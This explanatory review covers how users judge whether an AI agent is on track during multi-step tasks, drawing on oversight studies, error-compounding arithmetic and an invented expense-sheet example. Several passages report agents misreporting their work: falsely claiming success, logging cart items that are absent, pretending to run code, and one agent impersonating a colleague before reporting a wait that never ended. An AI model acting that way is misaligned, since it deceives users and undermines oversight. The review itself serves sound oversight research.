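# Users' judgements of whether an AI agent is on track during a multi-step task

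## What it means for an agent to be on track

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions such as clicks, searches, file edits or pieces of code. People give agents tasks that would take a person minutes or hours, such as booking a trip, changing a program or comparing prices across websites. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the final output. During a run, the user can let the agent continue, correct it or stop it. That choice depends on whether the user thinks the agent is on track, which involves several questions whose answers can differ.

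### What the agent does and what the user sees

Agents that operate a computer screen mostly repeat a short loop, which Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Should Users Check?* after trying nine such systems. The software takes a screenshot, a model that handles both images and text chooses the next action based on the screenshot and the request, and the agent clicks or types. A long task often takes 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. Coding agents follow a similar loop, with files and test results instead of screenshots.

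The user has a trace, the record of the run that the product displays. Magentic-UI, the web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, has a full trace: a plan, a line of text for every action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a store of screenshots. Other products offer less, and Zhou and colleagues found some with only a playback of screenshots. The trace can also differ from what the agent did. This was the most frequent error in their first study, which had eight participants. For example, the activity list had "click July 4th", but July 9th was selected in the screenshot.

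Following all this live is demanding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says a supervising user has to keep in mind the agent's goals, plan, present state and earlier actions, and argues that current interfaces do not give enough help with this. Many users would rather not follow a run live. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the twelve people who worked with live runs wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back.

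The rest of this section uses an invented example. A woman returns from a business trip with twelve receipts and asks an agent to enter them in her employer's expense sheet. Each receipt counts as one step, in which the agent reads the photograph and fills in a date, an amount and a category. The task resembles one that Zhou and colleagues gave their eight participants, in which an agent turned scanned invoices into a spreadsheet but entered values that did not match the invoices. After the fourth receipt, the woman looks at the screen.

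### Three questions in one

She may want to know whether the work is correct so far, meaning that the four lines contain no uncorrected error when she holds them against a fixed standard, here the receipts. She may want a forecast of success: the probability that the run will end in a correct sheet, allowing for errors the agent may yet repair. Or she may wonder whether the agent is still heading for what she wants, in other words whether it is working to the standard she would apply to the finished sheet. (An approval prompt, the request for permission that some products issue before a risky action, settles none of these. It asks whether one action is allowed.)

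In an easy run all the answers agree. Suppose instead that the agent enters a hotel bill of 118.40 as 181.40 on the third receipt, then finds and corrects the error at the ninth, when it compares the running total with her card statement. Between the third receipt and the correction, the work is not correct so far, although the forecast may have been good throughout and the agent was always pursuing what she wanted. After the correction the work is correct again, because the definition counts only errors that still stand. This assumes that no wrong figure left the sheet in the meantime. If the agent had sent a provisional total to the finance office after the fifth receipt, correcting the sheet would not correct the total it had sent. This is why Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that a correct final state can coexist with harmful intermediate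 actions.

People expect agents to correct their own errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, three participants who reviewed finished runs of a cooking game noticed that the result was wrong but failed to find the first error. The agent had kept acting after that error, and they had expected it to correct itself.

It is harder to judge whether an agent is on track when it has misread the request. Say a user asked for a spreadsheet of the net amounts on her receipts, meaning before tax, and the agent took "net" to mean what she finally paid. It correctly copies the total from the bottom of each receipt, so every line matches its receipt total but has been wrong for her purpose from the start. Comparing the lines with those totals more carefully will only make her more confident in a useless sheet. Wang and colleagues found similar cases when they had a language model annotate 95 finished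 runs of multi-agent systems that had failed. In 13 of the runs, the fault entered before the work began, mostly because a managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted task description. The other agents then worked on the wrong question, and sometimes a checking agent confirmed the solution.

The request can also leave a choice open. The hotel bill includes breakfast, and she never said whether the agent should put the whole sum under lodging or split off a line for meals. Until she decides, there is no fixed standard for judging the entry, and she may not know she has a decision to make. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this in live runs of a task that asked how much annual aquarium passes would save over daily tickets. The daily price varied by date. Three participants noticed, and they wanted different calculations, using the average price, the maximum, or weekend prices only.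 The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Only two people caught this, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

One remedy is for the agent to ask the user about every such choice, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that this would overburden the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) instead tests whether automatic monitors can pick out the consequential choices that the agent never brought to the user's attention during a long run. People also change their minds about what they want once they see some output, as discussed in the section "When the user's standard changes during the run".

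Experimenters mostly pick tasks with a right answer, because they can't score a participant's verdict without one. The numbers that follow therefore measure whether participants judged the agent correctly by a fixed standard, but they don't show whether that standard was the user's own.

### How errors compound

Per-step reliability, written p, is the probability that the agent carries out one step correctly, given that all earlier steps were correct. If p is the same at every step and the agent never repairs anything, the work is still correct after n steps with probability

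p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

Zhou and colleagues' model of checking assumes that a state is correct only if every action up to it was correct, and that a run that has gone wrong stays wrong. For a twelve-step image-editing task, they set the probability that each action is correct at 0.91, a value they derived from trial runs. If the expense agent is equally reliable, the four lines are all correct with probability 0.91⁴ = 0.69, and all twelve lines on the sheet with probability 0.91¹² = 0.32. The full sheet is more likely to have exactly one wrong entry (probability 0.38) than none.

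The same arithmetic shows how "correct so far" differs from the forecast. Suppose she has compared the first four lines with the receipts and knows they are right. Eight receipts remain, and the chance that the agent handles all of them correctly is 0.91⁸, or about 0.47, so the run is still slightly more likely than not to end with an error.

The value 0.91 comes from agents of 2025 and one kind of task, and small changes to it have large effects. At 0.91, the chance of flawless work falls below one half at the eighth step. At 0.99, Wang and colleagues calculate, it stays above one half until the 69th step, and all twelve receipts come out right 89% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to argue optimistically that once reliability is high, a slight gain per step allows a much longer task.

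*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats the formula's assumption of independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. In its reading of the evidence, runs tend to end either fine or badly derailed, and researchers cannot yet predict what triggers the derailment. Errors can also depend on each other. An agent that misreads one faded receipt will probably misread the others from the same printer. For a given average error rate, such clustering leaves more sheets without errors than the formula's 0.32 would suggest, and puts more errors in each of the rest. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding result consistent with this, in which edits by GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that drop.

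Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of repairing errors with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails for good with probability b. With illustrative values of 0.03 for q and 0.05 for b, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance that a run is clean after 100 steps from about 0.05 to about 0.6.

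A simplified version fits the receipts. It keeps the error rate at 0.09 per step, leaves out irreversible failure, and gives an agent with a wrong entry in the sheet a one-in-four chance of restoring the sheet to a correct state at each later step. With repair, the finished sheet is correct 74% of the time instead of 32%. The state after four receipts matters surprisingly little. A sheet that is correct at that point ends correct with probability 0.74, and one that contains an error does so with probability 0.71. Without repair, the two figures would be 0.47 and zero. Whether an early error should alarm her therefore depends almost entirely on how often the agent corrects its errors.

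That rate is hard to determine. Of the 95 failed runs, 34 included some response to a problem, usually a new plan or another attempt, and Wang and colleagues report that none of these responses fully removed the faulty state. But they had selected runs that failed, so the sample excluded any run that a repair had saved. The users who expected the cooking agent to correct itself were relying on a rate they had no way of knowing.

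### How far to believe "looks fine"

Real users miss some errors and reject some correct work, although the discussion so far has assumed they do neither. The hit rate, h, is the share of real errors that a user notices. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct work that a user calls wrong. Both rates are needed to measure accuracy, because a user who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing errors from correct work.

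The second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provides example values for h and f. Twelve people judged a web agent's finished answers using different summaries of its trace. With a summary that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they caught 65% of the wrong answers and accepted all the correct ones, so h = 0.65 and f = 0. With a flowchart of the agent's process, they caught 39% of the wrong answers and accepted 92% of the correct ones. These figures are rough because each design had only two wrong answers and one correct one, the tasks differed between designs, and for some tasks the researchers also counted "insufficient information to confirm" as a right response.

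Now let c be the prior probability that the work is correct, before anyone looks. Correct work makes up a share c of all cases, and the user passes a fraction 1 − f of it. Wrong work makes up 1 − c, and the user passes a fraction 1 − h of that. Among everything the user passes, the share that really is correct follows from Bayes' rule:

P(correct | passed) = c(1 − f) / [c(1 − f) + (1 − c)(1 − h)]

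The table applies this to the receipts, with per-step reliability 0.91 and no repair.

| Receipts entered | Correct before anyone looks (c) | Correct given "looks fine", h = 0.65, f = 0 | Correct given "looks fine", h = 0.39, f = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 97% | 94% |
| 4 | 69% | 86% | 77% |
| 8 | 47% | 72% | 57% |
| 12 | 32% | 58% | 42% |

The user in the third column is equally careful in every row and never rejects good work. When she says a sheet "looks fine", the probability that it is right is 86% for four receipts but 58% for twelve, because more of the longer sheets that reach her are wrong. With the weaker rates in the last column, passing inspection raises the probability that a twelve-receipt sheet is right only from 32% to 42%, so it is still more likely wrong than right. If h equals f, the two fractions cancel and the verdict gives no information, as with a person who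 passes everything unread. To be 95% sure that a twelve-receipt sheet she has passed is right, she would need a hit rate of about 97.5%, even with no false alarms.

The table assumes that h stays the same as the run grows. A longer sheet takes longer to read, which should lower the hit rate, but it also tends to contain more errors, and the user needs to notice only one to reject the sheet. Which effect is larger probably varies by task.

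Calibration is a separate matter, and means how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. A user who passes the twelve-receipt sheet with 58% confidence is well calibrated despite the errors she missed, while one who passes it with 95% confidence is poorly calibrated and will submit it without checking again. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people inspected finished code from an agent and repaired it where necessary. Some of the code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to resolve, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.30 where they had resolved the defect and 4.12 where they had not. A five-point rating is not a probability, so these numbers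 can't give an exact degree of overconfidence, but they do show that the confidence ratings were little use for telling good code from bad.

### A run in progress and a finished output

The hit rates above all come from people who judged finished work. A user who checks during a run has less evidence. If she approves the first four receipts, those lines are 86% likely to be correct, but that is not the chance that the run will succeed. If the agent repairs nothing, the finished sheet is only 41% likely to be correct (0.86 × 0.47). If she had approved the finished sheet instead, it would be 58% likely to be correct.

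Later evidence matters because errors tend to surface long after they enter. Wang and colleagues could measure this delay in most of the failed runs they analysed. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible failure was two thirds of the run. In a task with twelve receipts, the error would enter around the second or third and the failure would show around the tenth. An attentive reader might have noticed some of these errors sooner. In 32 of the 95 runs, the trace already contained evidence against the error when it entered. In another 36, such evidence appeared later but before the failure, and in the remaining 27 there was none. These findings all rest on a language model's annotations, which no second human reader has yet checked.

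One of their examples shows that a run can look normal after it has gone off track. An agent in a simulated company had to get a file location from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. A user who checked halfway through would have seen only an agent waiting for an answer, because the evidence of the mistake was near the beginning. Software also has difficulty predicting failure from early signs. Wang and colleagues cite research in which predictions made early in a run were barely better than chance at telling failures from successes on the same task.

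The user of a running agent can intervene. If she notices after four receipts that the agent has misread "net", she loses four lines of work. If she notices after twelve, she loses the whole sheet, and once the claim has gone to the finance office, she has to withdraw it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats monitoring a run, intervening in it and inspecting the final product as separate human roles. It adds that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action has notified the person but given them no control.

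This also changes how sure she needs to be. Accepting a finished sheet commits her to it, whereas letting a run continue commits her to very little, provided that she looks again before the agent does anything she cannot undo. She may therefore be sure enough to let the agent go on to the fifth receipt but not sure enough to submit the claim. The section "When a check is worth its cost" works out how often she should look.

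## What users look at, and which errors they miss

A user reviewing an expense sheet can check each line against a receipt, but few users have such records to check against. Someone who asks an agent whether an annual pass would pay off, for example, has to judge the work from the trace, the result and whatever they already know about the subject.

### What each part of the trace can show

Users can start judging an agent before it does anything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the authors' own company, about how they supervise agents. Some of this supervision came early, when the developers configured the agent and went over its plan with it. A plan shows how the agent has interpreted the request, so a user who studies it may catch a misreading while it is still easy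 to fix, but can't tell from it whether the agent will carry out the steps properly.

Once the run starts, the live view and the screenshots show the web page or program the agent is working on. The action list and the summaries are text that the agent's software generates about its own work. All four leave things out. The live view shows only the present moment. Screenshots record earlier moments, but Magentic-UI takes them at intervals, and each shows only the part of the page that was on display. An action list is quicker to read than a row of screenshots, but it may be wrong about what happened. Summaries are even shorter, and they tend to omit details that would reveal an error such as a mistyped date.

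Users can miss what an agent does even when they watch it live. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants followed runs in progress with the web page on one side of the screen and the agent's messages on the other. Seven struggled to follow both at once. Seven could not accurately recall afterwards what the agent had done, because they had missed quick actions such as adding an item to a cart. One mistook a technical description of the page's structure for the agent's reasoning. Some participants had chosen to hide the agent's actions or its stated reasons, which made the run harder to follow.

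Catching up afterwards takes effort too. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nine of the twelve people who worked with live runs found the text, screenshots or plans wordy, repetitive or hard to understand. One said it was hard to go back after missing the point at the time. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on simple tasks that the agents could generally manage. Even on these tasks, the researchers identified the sheer amount of communication from the agent as one of five main obstacles.

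### Three tasks at once

The Magentic-UI study gives the closest look at people judging runs in progress. Its twelve participants worked at a large technology firm and knew about agents but had not used Magentic-UI. In a one-hour session, they thought aloud while running three tasks at once, a setup meant to encourage switching between tasks. They then ran a task of their own choosing.

One of the set tasks was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the shopping cart. Of nine completed attempts, one was wrong. Another was to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and save their names and links to a file in alphabetical order. Five of ten attempts were wrong. The third was the aquarium question from the previous section, and ten of twelve answers were wrong.

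Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so these errors got past both the agent and the person. They don't show what share of the agent's errors participants missed, because an error that a participant caught and fixed would have left a correct result. The researchers also marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, and leaving out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

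The aquarium task is worth working through. The family has two adults, a child of five and a child of two, and plans four visits. Let a be the daily price for an adult, y the price for the five-year-old and t the price for the two-year-old (which may be zero), and let M be the cost of the annual passes. The saving is

4 × (2a + y + t) − M.

The agent often could not find y, and in six runs it used an estimate and carried on. If the estimate is 5 dollars too low, the saving comes out 20 dollars too low but is still believable. A user who repeats the multiplication will find it correct but cannot tell from the saving alone that one of its inputs was a guess.

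Three of the six participants concerned noticed the estimate, but none of the three found the correct answer. The sample is so small that the true rate of noticing could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

Many people would repeat the multiplication, though. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve other people judged finished runs. Nine of them checked parts of the task with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and the researchers observed that these participants often missed errors in other parts.

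### Who read the trace

Most participants in the live study did not read the whole trace. Four concentrated on the final result, and another four looked further only when something in the output seemed unlikely or wrong. The researchers' examples of a thorough checker and a cursory checker were both in this second group, so even a thorough user may wait for a sign of trouble before looking closely. When participants checked, the most popular sources were the live view and the screenshots, with seven users each, and six relied on the text.

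Checking output only when something looks wrong saves users a great deal of effort when most output is good. This catches errors that make the output look odd, such as a negative price or an empty file, but misses plausible ones, such as a reported saving that is off by 20 dollars.

Three participants had doubts about what the agent was doing but did not follow them up. During the aquarium task, one of them noticed that the agent was not on the official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." This participant had already seen the problem in the trace, so a clearer display would not have changed the outcome.

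Letting an error pass can also be a sensible decision. One participant noticed that the recipe file held only five of the six tuna appetisers and thought five were probably enough. An experiment that records only whether people accept the output would count this as a missed error. (Several participants also changed what they wanted once they had seen some results, which "When the user's standard changes during the run" discusses.)

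Participants may have checked lightly partly because they were new to the product. Eight expected that, with more time, they could try out requests, learn what the system could do and then focus their checks on its weak spots. An hour was too short to find out whether they would.

### From a wrong result to the wrong step

A user who sees that a result is wrong still has to find where the run went wrong before she can tell the agent what to fix. Zhou and colleagues studied this in the small study that preceded their model of checking. Eight people each did five tasks (planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked), for a total of 40 trials. The researchers used three publicly available agents, Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. They told participants to check every step in the first task. In the other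 four, participants checked only at the end, so 32 of the 40 trials concern finished runs.

Participants repeatedly followed a sequence that the researchers named confirmation, diagnosis, correction, redo (CDCR). They first compared the final screenshot with the result they expected. If the two differed, they skimmed the history for an overview, then worked forward from the beginning through the descriptions and screenshots until they reached the wrong step. They told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent replanned and redid the work from that step on.

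The woman checking the expense sheet would notice an implausible total and skim the entries. She would then go back through the receipts in order, starting with the first, and find the wrong hotel bill at the third. After giving the agent the right amount, she would wait for it to redo the third receipt and everything after it. Both the search and the wait can get longer as the run does, and "When a check is worth its cost" describes how Zhou and colleagues used this to schedule checks.

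All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 a diagnosis and 33 a correction, which looks much better than the aquarium result. But unlike in the aquarium study, the researchers asked participants to say aloud whether the work was correct and how they were locating errors, and participants had no second or third task to attend to. Some of the errors were also large; one participant complained that the results were far from what they had intended. The instruction to check at the end probably shaped the sequence too, because participants judged the final result before searching the history.

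Participants missed an error in five trials. Two were hotel bookings, a task in which the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections. Whether that counts as an error depends on the traveller. The other three were the cooking-game runs from the previous section, in which participants had expected the agent to repair its first mistake. The game always ran with Browser Use, which offered a playback of screenshots but no list of actions. That may have made the first mistake harder to find, but the study can't separate the effect of the display from that of the game.

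Knowing the task made diagnosis quicker. Two participants who were very experienced with Overcooked skipped the step-by-step search and went straight to the important moments, such as when the player put soup on the wrong pad. In two invoice trials, participants found minor errors and fixed the downloaded file themselves instead of asking the agent to redo it.

The stage counts are best treated as approximate, because they don't quite fit these cases. At least three trials reached diagnosis without anyone finding the first error, yet only two trials dropped out between diagnosis and correction.

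### Code that passes its checks

Unlike someone booking a hotel, programmers can run tests to check an agent's work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had trouble reviewing code written by agents, and one way they coped was to treat test results as guarantees that the code was correct.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described similar shortcuts. One looks at a few functions and continues without reading the code. Another doesn't go through much of the agent's work "unless it is not working". Several did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI system citing an article that did not exist. Participants also said they checked less when a task mattered little, they were in a hurry, or the system had done well so far. Because these are memories of everyday use, they show how people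 explain their checking but not how often it fails.

The experiment that followed examined what happens when code passes its tests but is still wrong. Each of the 36 participants, whose overconfidence the previous section described, had an agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a silent defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, and two failed the checks and came with a comment naming the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They judged code that the agent had already delivered, so the results don't directly measure how well people follow an agent while it works.

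Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they could not move on until the checks passed. Their success in identifying the 71 silent defects depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Silent defect | Example that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that merely follow each other | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
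| Build a roster for each class | Drops people from every class after their first | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings listed out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request listed later | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates tags that differ only in capitals | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
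| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The overall miss rate of 61% therefore reflects these six defects more than programmers in general. Participants' confidence was barely related to how difficult the task was. Their confidence averaged 4.08 out of 5 on the class-times task, where one person in twelve succeeded.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. In 23 of these, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in the other two they resolved the defect without such a targeted check. The targeted checks produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but participants misread that evidence in five of them and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in another four.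 So in about four fifths of the failures to resolve the defect, the participant had never produced evidence that exposed it.

In the charges task, a user could run a reasonable test and still miss the error. Testing a cancelled charge would check a real requirement, but the code handled cancellations correctly. To find the error, the user had to think of testing a refund or spot the faulty line by reading the code.

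Programmers who knew more Python resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Together with the results for the Overcooked players, this suggests that knowing the task helps more than knowing the tool, and that users who delegate work because they can't do it themselves are badly placed to judge it.

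The researchers also recorded gaze with smart glasses, and heart and breathing measures with a watch, to look for signs that a person was evaluating the work properly. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from failures. Across all participants, people moved their eyes to a new point less often on tasks where they resolved the defect, but the 16 who resolved one defect and missed another moved their eyes more often on the task where they succeeded.

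Simpler signs were better indicators of whether participants had resolved the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time on the successful tasks and 43% on the others, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of confidence. The 16 participants with one success and one failure rated their thoroughness almost one point out of five higher on the task where they succeeded.

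Participants also resolved more silent defects later in the session. They resolved 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks led them to recognise the defect more often. Practice could explain this improvement just as well as the feedback could. A visible failure seems to have helped only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people.

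### Errors on the screen and errors off it

Some errors create a mismatch between two things on the screen. In the trip-planning run from the previous section, the action list and the screenshot showed different dates, so a user could find the error by comparing them, even if she knew nothing about travel. A user who knows which date she asked for can catch the same error from the final booking alone.

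A false status report is harder to catch because it gives the user a reason not to check. In the single failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, and believed it. A glance at the browser would have shown that the cart held only two. The same participant was one of only two to catch the agent's assumption about where the family lived, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the miss.

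Tidier summaries can still mislead users if they draw on the same log. The new displays that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built for their later studies of finished runs followed the log even where it was wrong. If the agent had falsely reported a requirement as met, the display also showed it as met.

In real coding sessions, agents make many false reports about their own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It found 16,118 such episodes. In 23% of them the agent had misreported its work, for instance by wrongly claiming success, and this share grew over time even as episodes overall became rarer. The evidence is valuable because it comes from people doing their own work with an agent over many turns. But it includes only problems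 that a developer noticed and raised in the chat, so although it shows that developers catch some false reports, it can't show how many they believe.

The same limit applies to the most common complaint in those sessions, that the agent had broken an explicit instruction (38% of episodes). Agents may break instructions especially often, but developers may also notice this more readily than other errors because they wrote the instructions and know what to look for.

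When an agent leaves something out, the user has no wrong item to notice. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the site's appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. A file with recipes missing still lists names and links in alphabetical order, as a complete one would. To notice the gap, a user would have to know the site or visit it herself, which is the work she had hoped to avoid. In the last study of finished runs, all twelve participants felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One explained the difficulty: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

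Even a user who reads everything can miss an assumption that the agent doesn't state. The aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim the price for Washington residents, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the agent consistently treated the user as a non-resident. On a children's museum website that displayed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently treated the user as a resident. The assumption seems to have depended on the page's layout, since nothing about the user had changed. The action list has no entry for a box that the agent never ticks, so a resident could check every listed action against the screenshots, find that they matched, and still have the wrong price unless she thought to ask whether residents pay less.

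## Why a reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result

People who accept a wrong answer from an agent have often looked at how the agent worked. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to judge finished runs and explain their verdicts. Six justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The researchers describe this as the most salient trend in overreliance, or accepting wrong output from an AI system. Chatbot users reason similarly. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable".

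A user may reason that an agent's answer is probably right because the agent took the steps she would have taken, and such steps usually lead to the right answer. People often judge colleagues this way. With an agent, though, the description she reads may leave out a bad step, and sensible steps may lead to wrong answers more often than she expects.

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence of a correct result if wrong runs look reasonable almost as often as correct ones. In the expense example, an agent that enters a hotel bill of 118.40 as 181.40 opens the same photograph and fills in the same fields as an agent that gets the amount right. Suppose that 95% of correct runs and 80% of wrong runs look reasonable to the user (both figures are invented). By Bayes' rule, seeing a reasonable process then raises the probability of a correct result from 50% to only 54%, while seeing an odd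 one lowers it to 20%.

### Good plans with wrong results

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest study of how people judge an agent's plan. It recruited 347 people online and analysed data from 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or wrote unusually poor plans. Each participant did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, now several generations old, which wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The study divided participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they were involved in its execution. Those who were involved followed a simulated run in progress and approved, corrected or replaced each action, while the others let the agent execute the plan automatically.

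The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene in the run. They all saw the same plans, which the researchers had rated from 1 to 5. A plan rated 5 covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details.

| Task | Rating of the plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
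| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book two flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of participants trusted each plan, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. The Japan plan did not have this flaw, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Across all tasks and groups, the correlation between a plan's rating and whether participants trusted it was only 0.06.

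Even the researchers' ratings, which were much better informed than a user's impression, predicted success only moderately. Of the 717 runs whose plans got the top rating, 235 (about a third) still ended wrong. Nearly all of these failures were of two kinds that a user can't see in a plan. In almost half of the 235, the agent chose the right action but gave it a wrong detail, such as a value that did not match the request. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

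Bad plans were more informative than good ones. Runs whose plans received one of the two lowest ratings succeeded 1.8% of the time. Those with a rating of 3 or 4 succeeded 59% of the time, not far below the 67% for the top rating. Different tasks had different plans, so these figures reflect task difficulty as well as plan quality. They do fit the arithmetic above, where a visible fault lowers the probability of success far more than its absence raises it.

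Watching the agent carry out the plan did not reliably expose the failures. In the currency task, every result was wrong for participants who could not edit the plan. Among them, 52% of those who let the agent work automatically and 56% of those who approved each action still trusted the execution. The exchange that the second group approved may have looked fine, and they were not asked to approve the other one.

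### What taking part did to people's judgement

He et al. expected that people who helped with the planning or the execution would judge the agent better and get better results. They called trust "calibrated" when a participant trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. This measures accuracy rather than calibration as defined in the first section. Participants in each of the four groups judged the execution correctly about 65% of the time.

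Their equivalent measure for plans was about 50% in every group, but it is harder to interpret. They asked participants whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but marked the answers against the plan's rating. Trusting the Japan plan therefore counted as right, although 94% of the automatic runs failed, and trusting the credit card plan counted as wrong, although it usually worked.

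People's involvement did not consistently improve the agent's results either. The agent got 54% of tasks right when it worked alone, 47% when people helped only with planning, 53% when they helped only with execution, and 56% when they helped with both. None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

The averages combine effects that ran in opposite directions. Editing the currency plans raised success from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged plans that had been fine. In the alarm task, success was 95% and 89% in the groups that left the plan alone, and 75% and 82% in the groups that could edit it. Intervening in the execution helped most with the Japan trip, where participants could see the agent choose an unsuitable itinerary and correct it. With the original plan, this raised success from 6% to 23%, so more than three quarters of the people who could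 correct the choice still ended up with a wrong trip.

Participants who took part in planning were less confident about the plan, and those who took part in execution were less confident about the execution. They also reported a heavier mental workload. Their lower confidence may have been a sensible response to seeing more of the agent's mistakes, but it did not make their judgements more accurate.

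### Following the procedure and getting the answer

An agent can also carry out nearly every step properly and still get the wrong result because it fails at one. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote checklists of the steps an agent should take and had a language model score finished runs against them. One task was to find the points scored by all Formula 1 drivers older than 28 in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen made a famous remark. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure, the highest of the three agents, but its answer was wrong because it failed at the step of identifying the drivers. The agent using GPT-4.1 got the right answer with a score of 84. It lost points because it did the final addition itself when the checklist required a code tool.

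Over 15 tasks from an existing benchmark, an agent using o3-mini scored 44 for procedure against 70 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet it answered six questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini answered five. A gap of one question is too small to show which model is better, but the results do show that an agent can score much lower on procedure without getting fewer answers right. Agents sometimes reached a right answer by reading a caption instead of analysing the image, or an abstract instead of the paper. Gritta and colleagues argue that such shortcuts are unacceptable in critical uses even when they work, because a correct answer can hide a fragile method. That is a good reason to care about the process, but it is different from wanting to know whether a particular answer is right.

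Researchers have observed agents that pretended to run code or read a website. A user who reads the account of such a run may find every step sensible, even though some of the steps never happened.

### What a plausible account leaves out

A summary can hide an error, as in the flowcharts that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. One box could stand for a repeated task, such as finding reviews for six hikes. If the agent misread the reviews of one hike, the shape of the chart would stay the same. One participant said a flowchart was not enough to find an error unless a whole step rested on a wrong assumption.

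Missing steps are even harder to spot, because the reader has to think of them herself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one chain of reasoning in which a model judged whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error.

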